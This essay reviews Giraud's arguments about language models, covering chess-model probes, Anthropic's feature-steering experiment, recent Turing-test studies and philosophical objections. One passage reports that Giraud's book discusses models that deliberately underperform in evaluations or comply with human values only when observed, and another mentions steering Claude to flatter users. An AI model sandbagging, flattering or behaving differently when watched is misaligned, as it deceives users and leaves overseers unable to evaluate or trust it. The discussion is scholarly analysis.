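The model also represented how good the players were, which the game record never stated. A probe could tell weak players from strong ones with about 90 per cent accuracy. When games began with 20 random moves, the model played badly, apparently because it was predicting the moves of bad players. Adding a pattern for high skill raised the larger model's score against Stockfish from 16.7 to 43.2 per cent.

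This is strong evidence against the claim that a system trained to predict text can only recombine fragments, but weaker evidence about understanding in general. Chess has exact rules, and the list of moves determines the position, whereas a conversation about grief or politics determines very little. Karvonen himself says chess lacks the ambiguity of natural language. A defender of the parrot description could also accept that the model tracks the board but still insist that it has no idea what a game is or why anyone would want to win one.

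### The Golden Gate Bridge and later work

Giraud's other example comes from ordinary language. In 2024 Anthropic found patterns of activity inside its language model Claude that corresponded to particular subjects and kinds of behaviour. When researchers artificially strengthened one of them, Claude mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge compulsively. Altering another made it flatter the user. The experiment extends the idea of internal representations to a large commercial model, but it is less precise than the chess experiment, because a representation of a chessboard can be checked square by square and there is no comparable way to check everything a model might represent about a bridge.

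Both results are more than two years old, and researchers now ask how the representations arise. In *Understanding How Chess-Playing Language Models Compute Linear Board Representations* (2025), Mei proposed an algorithm by which a chess-trained model works out the position from the moves. This matters to Giraud's argument because finding a representation of the board inside the network does not explain how the model computes it. A step-by-step account would show whether the model applies something like the rules of chess or a collection of shortcuts that usually give the same answer.

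Anthropic found the bridge pattern with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activity down into many separate patterns. In chess-trained models, where researchers can check every alteration against a real board, simple linear probes are much better than sparse autoencoders at changing the model's representation of the position. A pattern that looks meaningful may therefore be a poor guide to how the model stores information. The case against calling these models parrots is strongest where researchers can check their interpretations, as they can in chess.

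## Have language models passed the test, and what does Giraud conclude?

Language models have passed the five-minute version of the imitation game, but only when the experimenters gave them a character to play. With no time limit, interrogators in New Zealand identified GPT-4-Turbo as a machine almost every time, while a newer model fooled interrogators in Finland about half the time.

### Five minutes with a persona prompt

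*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) describes experiments whose first results were released in March 2025. Jones and Bergen ran two tests, one on students at their own university and one on people from an online recruitment site, and registered their plans in advance. In total, 284 people played eight rounds each. In each round, the interrogator held two typed conversations side by side, one with a human and one with a machine, and after five minutes had to decide which was the human.

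The machines were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1, and ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s. In some rounds, Jones and Bergen gave GPT-4.5 and LLaMa a persona prompt, telling them to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. In other rounds, the researchers only asked the model to convince the interrogator that it was human.

| Machine | Persona prompt? | Rounds in which interrogators chose the machine as the human |
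|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | yes | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 | yes | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 | no | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | no | 36% |
| ELIZA | no | 23% |
| GPT-4o | no | 21% |

Turing forecast that interrogators would be right at most 70 per cent of the time. They were right 27 per cent of the time against GPT-4.5 with a persona and 64 per cent without one, so GPT-4.5 met the forecast in both cases, about 25 years later than he expected.

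The 73 per cent is an odd result for an imitation. If the machine had conversed exactly like a human, interrogators could only have guessed, and they would have picked it as the human half the time. They picked it far more often, so something in the conversations did distinguish the two players, and the interrogators took it for a sign of humanity. Anyone who reversed their verdicts would have been right 73 per cent of the time.

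A persona also helps to hide a machine's weaknesses, because a shy young person who types in slang can be brief, vague or ignorant without arousing suspicion. In 2014, the organisers of a contest at the University of Reading announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the test. Its developers had given it the persona of a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, so judges would not expect perfect English or wide knowledge.

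### Interrogators with all the time they want

Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025), in *The Imitation Game According To Turing*, objected that earlier experimenters had imposed a five-minute limit that was not in Turing's rules. In their own experiment at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, interrogators questioned GPT-4-Turbo and a human with no time limit, and identified the machine in 36 of 37 games.

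They also ran the party game Turing started from, in which a man poses as a woman, and used the result to set the pass mark. Interrogators identified the man in 16 of 37 games, or 43 per cent. To pass, GPT-4-Turbo had to be identified no more often than the man, but interrogators identified it far more often.

It's unclear whether the extra time explains this result. The games against the machine lasted about 14 minutes on average, and only four of the 74 games of both kinds ended within five. Temtsin and colleagues found no significant effect of a game's length on whether the interrogator was right. That doesn't prove time is unimportant, because interrogators stopped when they felt sure, so an easy opponent would make for a short game. Interrogators were also wrong in only one game against the machine, which left hardly any variation to explain.

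The model and its prompt may matter more. The New Zealand experimenters used GPT-4-Turbo, which is older than GPT-4.5, and prompted it to play a local student who wrote formally, in no more than two sentences, with frequent grammatical mistakes. A formal writer who keeps making mistakes is a less convincing character than Jones and Bergen's slangy introvert. The result can't be due to expert interrogators, because the experimenters kept computer science and philosophy students out of the games against the machine.

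### What score counts as a pass?

In 2025 Restrepo Echavarría argued that ChatGPT-4 fails the Turing test and that nobody had run a minimally serious version of it. In *ChatGPT-4 and other LLMs in the Turing Test*, Giunti (2025) replies that this verdict is based on rigid criteria and limited data. He accepts both the three-player game and the two-player version, in which the interrogator talks to a single respondent and says whether it is human. He also distinguishes an absolute criterion for passing from relative ones.

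Let *p* be the probability that interrogators judge the machine to be human, and *q* the probability that they judge a real human to be human. The machine passes Giunti's absolute criterion if *p* is at least *q*. In the three-player game, the interrogator must choose exactly one player as the human, so *q* = 1 − *p* and *p* must be at least 50 per cent for the machine to pass. In the two-player game, the judgements are independent, and *q* can be much higher than 50 per cent.

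This changes the verdict on an earlier two-player test that Jones and Bergen ran in 2024. Interrogators judged GPT-4 human 54 per cent of the time and real humans 67 per cent of the time. GPT-4 passed by Jones and Bergen's threshold of 50 per cent, but it failed Giunti's absolute criterion because it fell 13 points short of the human score. A relative criterion measures how close the machine came, and by simple division GPT-4 achieved about 80 per cent of the human score.

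Turing's forecast sets an even lower bar. *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on machines that imitate particular individuals, describes an online game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with a human or a language model. Players facing a bot recognised it 60 per cent of the time. That result meets the forecast if we ignore the shorter conversations, but the bots would fail a test that required them to fool half the players. Of the usual criteria, Giunti's absolute criterion seems closest to Turing's question, because it compares the machine with a human player instead of a fixed number.

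### The test in Finnish

In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail the test in Finnish because models are trained on much less Finnish than English, and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the formal language. In May 2026 they ran 36 three-player games without a time limit. They described the experiment to the model and asked it to write a suitable prompt, rather than inventing a persona themselves. The prompt described a Finn aged 18 to 35 who sometimes forgets details, answers evasively and avoids lists and balanced arguments.

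At the end, 17 interrogators were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. Segersven and Henttonen had defined a pass as a result not significantly different from chance, so the model passed.

This is good evidence that the near-perfect detection in New Zealand doesn't hold for newer models, but weaker evidence that interrogators were reduced to guessing, because a small sample can easily miss a real difference. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect identification, the average score was 0.03, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −0.30 to 0.36. At the upper end, interrogators would be right about two times in three. The games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, but everyone was interrogating one person while answering another, and interrogators asked only about five questions each. The experimenters also told the model to match the length of the human's answer, which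 removed one possible clue.

Interrogators went wrong most often when they relied on style. They cited colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author in 23 judgements, of which only two were right, 15 were wrong and six were undecided. They did better when they probed for known weaknesses of language models or asked about memories and tastes. Style had been the best guide in earlier games of this kind between people, because outsiders struggled to write like members of the group, but the machine was good at slang.

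### Is the machine human-like, or is the interrogator missing something?

Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, designed an experiment to separate these two explanations. Each of 3,824 people read a short story about a situation such as a deception or misunderstanding, then two written answers to a question about it, one by a human and one by GPT-4 or GPT-5. Some had to pick the human answer and others the machine's. This was not a full imitation game, because there was no conversation and nobody had told the models to pass for human.

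The experimenters used a sensitivity score, on which zero means guessing, to measure how well people told the answers apart. When people looked for the human answer, their score fell from 1.10 with GPT-4 to 0.27 with GPT-5. But when GPT-5 took the interrogator's place, it scored about 2 on the same task. A simple statistical model could also separate human answers from GPT-5's with 92.5 per cent accuracy, using features such as punctuation and typing errors. Most people missed the remaining differences, and many still treated length as a clue, which had worked against GPT-4 but no longer did.

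Practice may help, since frequent chatbot users were better at spotting GPT-5's answers, although not at picking out the human ones. But Jones and Bergen found no consistent link between accuracy and either knowledge of language models or frequency of chatbot use, according to *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), which reuses their transcripts to test language models as interrogators.

More text doesn't reliably help either. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people compared online discussions among several users with ones a language model had generated. They identified the human discussion 61 per cent of the time, and longer discussions were not significantly easier. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) describes group conversations among 17 people and 19 language models in which everyone was both player and interrogator. Participants still sometimes took models for humans.

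### Giraud's lost monopoly

Anselin's review does not report any verdict from Giraud on these experiments. Giraud's thesis that humans have "lost the monopoly of language" does not depend on their results, because even a chatbot that most people recognise as a chatbot can explain a contract or argue about free will, which until recently only humans could do.

Anselin thinks the thesis needs qualifying because it depends on what "speaking" means. He accepts that language models now rival us if speaking means producing coherent text in an exchange that nobody can distinguish from a conversation with a person. He finds the answer much less clear if speaking also requires an intention, lived experience and a place in social practices. The experiments are almost entirely about the first meaning.

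### A simulator that plays a person

Giraud sees language models as simulators with no intentions of their own. This view fits the experiments well, since a model with a persona prompt is playing a part someone assigned to it.

Jones describes the game differently in UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*. "The Turing test is a game about lying for the models," he says, adding that they seem to be very good at it. On Giraud's view, the models can't literally be lying, because a liar intends someone to believe something false. When GPT-4.5 claims to be a shy young human, it is the experimenters who wrote the prompt who intend to deceive, and the model produces what such a character would say.

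If that is right, we can't infer from a pass whether the model shares its character's traits. GPT-4.5's score rose from 36 to 73 per cent with a different prompt, although the network was the same, and it would be strange to conclude that the prompt had given it more of a mind. But playing the part well still takes ability, because the model has to work out what the character would say in reply to questions that nobody foresaw. In Turing's party game, a man can say he has long hair when he doesn't and still show that he can think about how a woman might answer. Giraud can therefore treat a pass as evidence of competence while ignoring everything the character claims about itself.

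Anselin finds a tension in Giraud's position. Giraud distinguishes autonomy of means (planning how to reach a goal), of ends (choosing goals) and of values (changing one's principles), and Anselin takes him to grant language models some degree of all three. The book also discusses models that deliberately do badly in evaluations, or that comply with human values only when observed. Anselin objects that a simulator without intentions can hardly have autonomous values. He would rather say that a complex statistical system gives unpredictable results when conditions change, though he concedes the practical dangers may be much the same.

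One way to reconcile the two claims is to attribute the autonomy to the character. A simulator with no goals of its own might simulate someone who plans, changes their principles and conceals what they want. But if the character has states that play all the causal roles of an intention, it is hard for a functionalist to say why they aren't real intentions. Giraud is a functionalist, so to keep his distinction between simulators and agents, he would need to show that some of those roles are missing, perhaps because the character's goals vanish when the prompt changes.

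### Enthoven and the philosophy exam

Giraud's dispute with Raphaël Enthoven concerns a different way of judging machine writing. *Épreuve du bac de philo* (Pessis, 2023), published in *Le Figaro*, announced that Enthoven and ChatGPT would both take the philosophy paper of the baccalauréat, the French school-leaving exam, at the same time as the pupils on 14 June 2023. The writer Éliette Abécassis, who is qualified to teach philosophy, was to referee.

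In Gilbert's *Serial Thinker Interview*, the grader Lev Fraenckel, a philosopher with his own YouTube channel, recalls Giraud's response. He was presumably describing the contest that convinced Enthoven that AI could never do philosophy. Giraud's reply, in a dialogue, was about how to frame philosophical problems, a skill French teachers value highly. Before answering a question such as whether happiness is a matter of reason, a pupil has to show why it is difficult and what is at stake.

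Fraenckel mentions the dialogue only briefly and doesn't say which examples Giraud used. Enthoven's "never" covers every future model and every prompt, and one disappointing paper cannot support a claim that broad. If Giraud produced even a few good problems framed by AI, he refuted the claim that it cannot frame them, but he did not show that it philosophises as well as the best humans.

An exam also differs from the imitation game because a grader judges how good a paper is, while an interrogator tries to work out whether a human or a machine wrote it. A brilliant essay might give the machine away, as perfect arithmetic would in Turing's game, and a clumsy one might pass as the work of a tired pupil. A fair test of Enthoven's view would mix machine papers with human ones and hide who wrote each, so that the grader's opinion of machines could not influence the mark.

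Enthoven could still reply that philosophy is the thinking someone does, and that even an excellent paper is only the product of that thinking. This reply would be close to a more careful objection.

### What the reader supplies

Éloïse Boisseau made that objection in two 2024 papers that Anselin cites against Giraud, "Imitation and Large Language Models" and "The Metonymical Trap". Metonymy means naming one thing by something connected with it, as when people say "the Élysée" to mean the French president. The trap Boisseau describes is to go, in the same way, from calling a text intelligent to calling the machine that produced it intelligent.

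One of the Finnish games illustrates the danger. An interrogator asked what advice the players would give their ten-year-old selves. One player, apparently the model, said not to worry so much about other people's opinions and to enjoy one's hobbies even if they were a little embarrassing. The interrogator decided this was the human, citing a missing comma and a colloquial verb. A language model was never ten years old, so the childhood behind the advice existed only in the reader's imagination.

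A functionalist can answer part of this. In the chess experiment, researchers removed a piece from the model's internal representation of the board, and its moves changed accordingly. They would have changed whether or not anybody read them and found them clever, so at least some of the organisation is in the machine. This answer works much less well for the advice, because the model has no childhood for a representation to track.

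Anselin's other conditions for speech are harder for Giraud to meet. He has already said that models lack intentions of their own, so if speaking requires them, he must either deny that machines speak or give up part of the simulator view. As for experience, Segersven and Henttonen mention an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a language model handled the slang and the facts but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. A functionalist might say that it lacked the right connections to a body. But a later model could learn to describe fear perfectly by reading more climbers' memoirs, and succeeding in the game would not show that it had ever been afraid.

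The critics disagree about social practice. Segersven and Henttonen think people who dismiss the performance as mere mimicry underrate how much a player must know to pass as a member of a community, and they see the game as a test of that knowledge. But belonging to a community also involves keeping promises and answering for one's advice after the conversation is over. Functionalists can count these behaviors among the causes and effects that make something a speaker. They would then have to look for them outside the typed conversation, because the character in a persona prompt usually disappears when the game ends.
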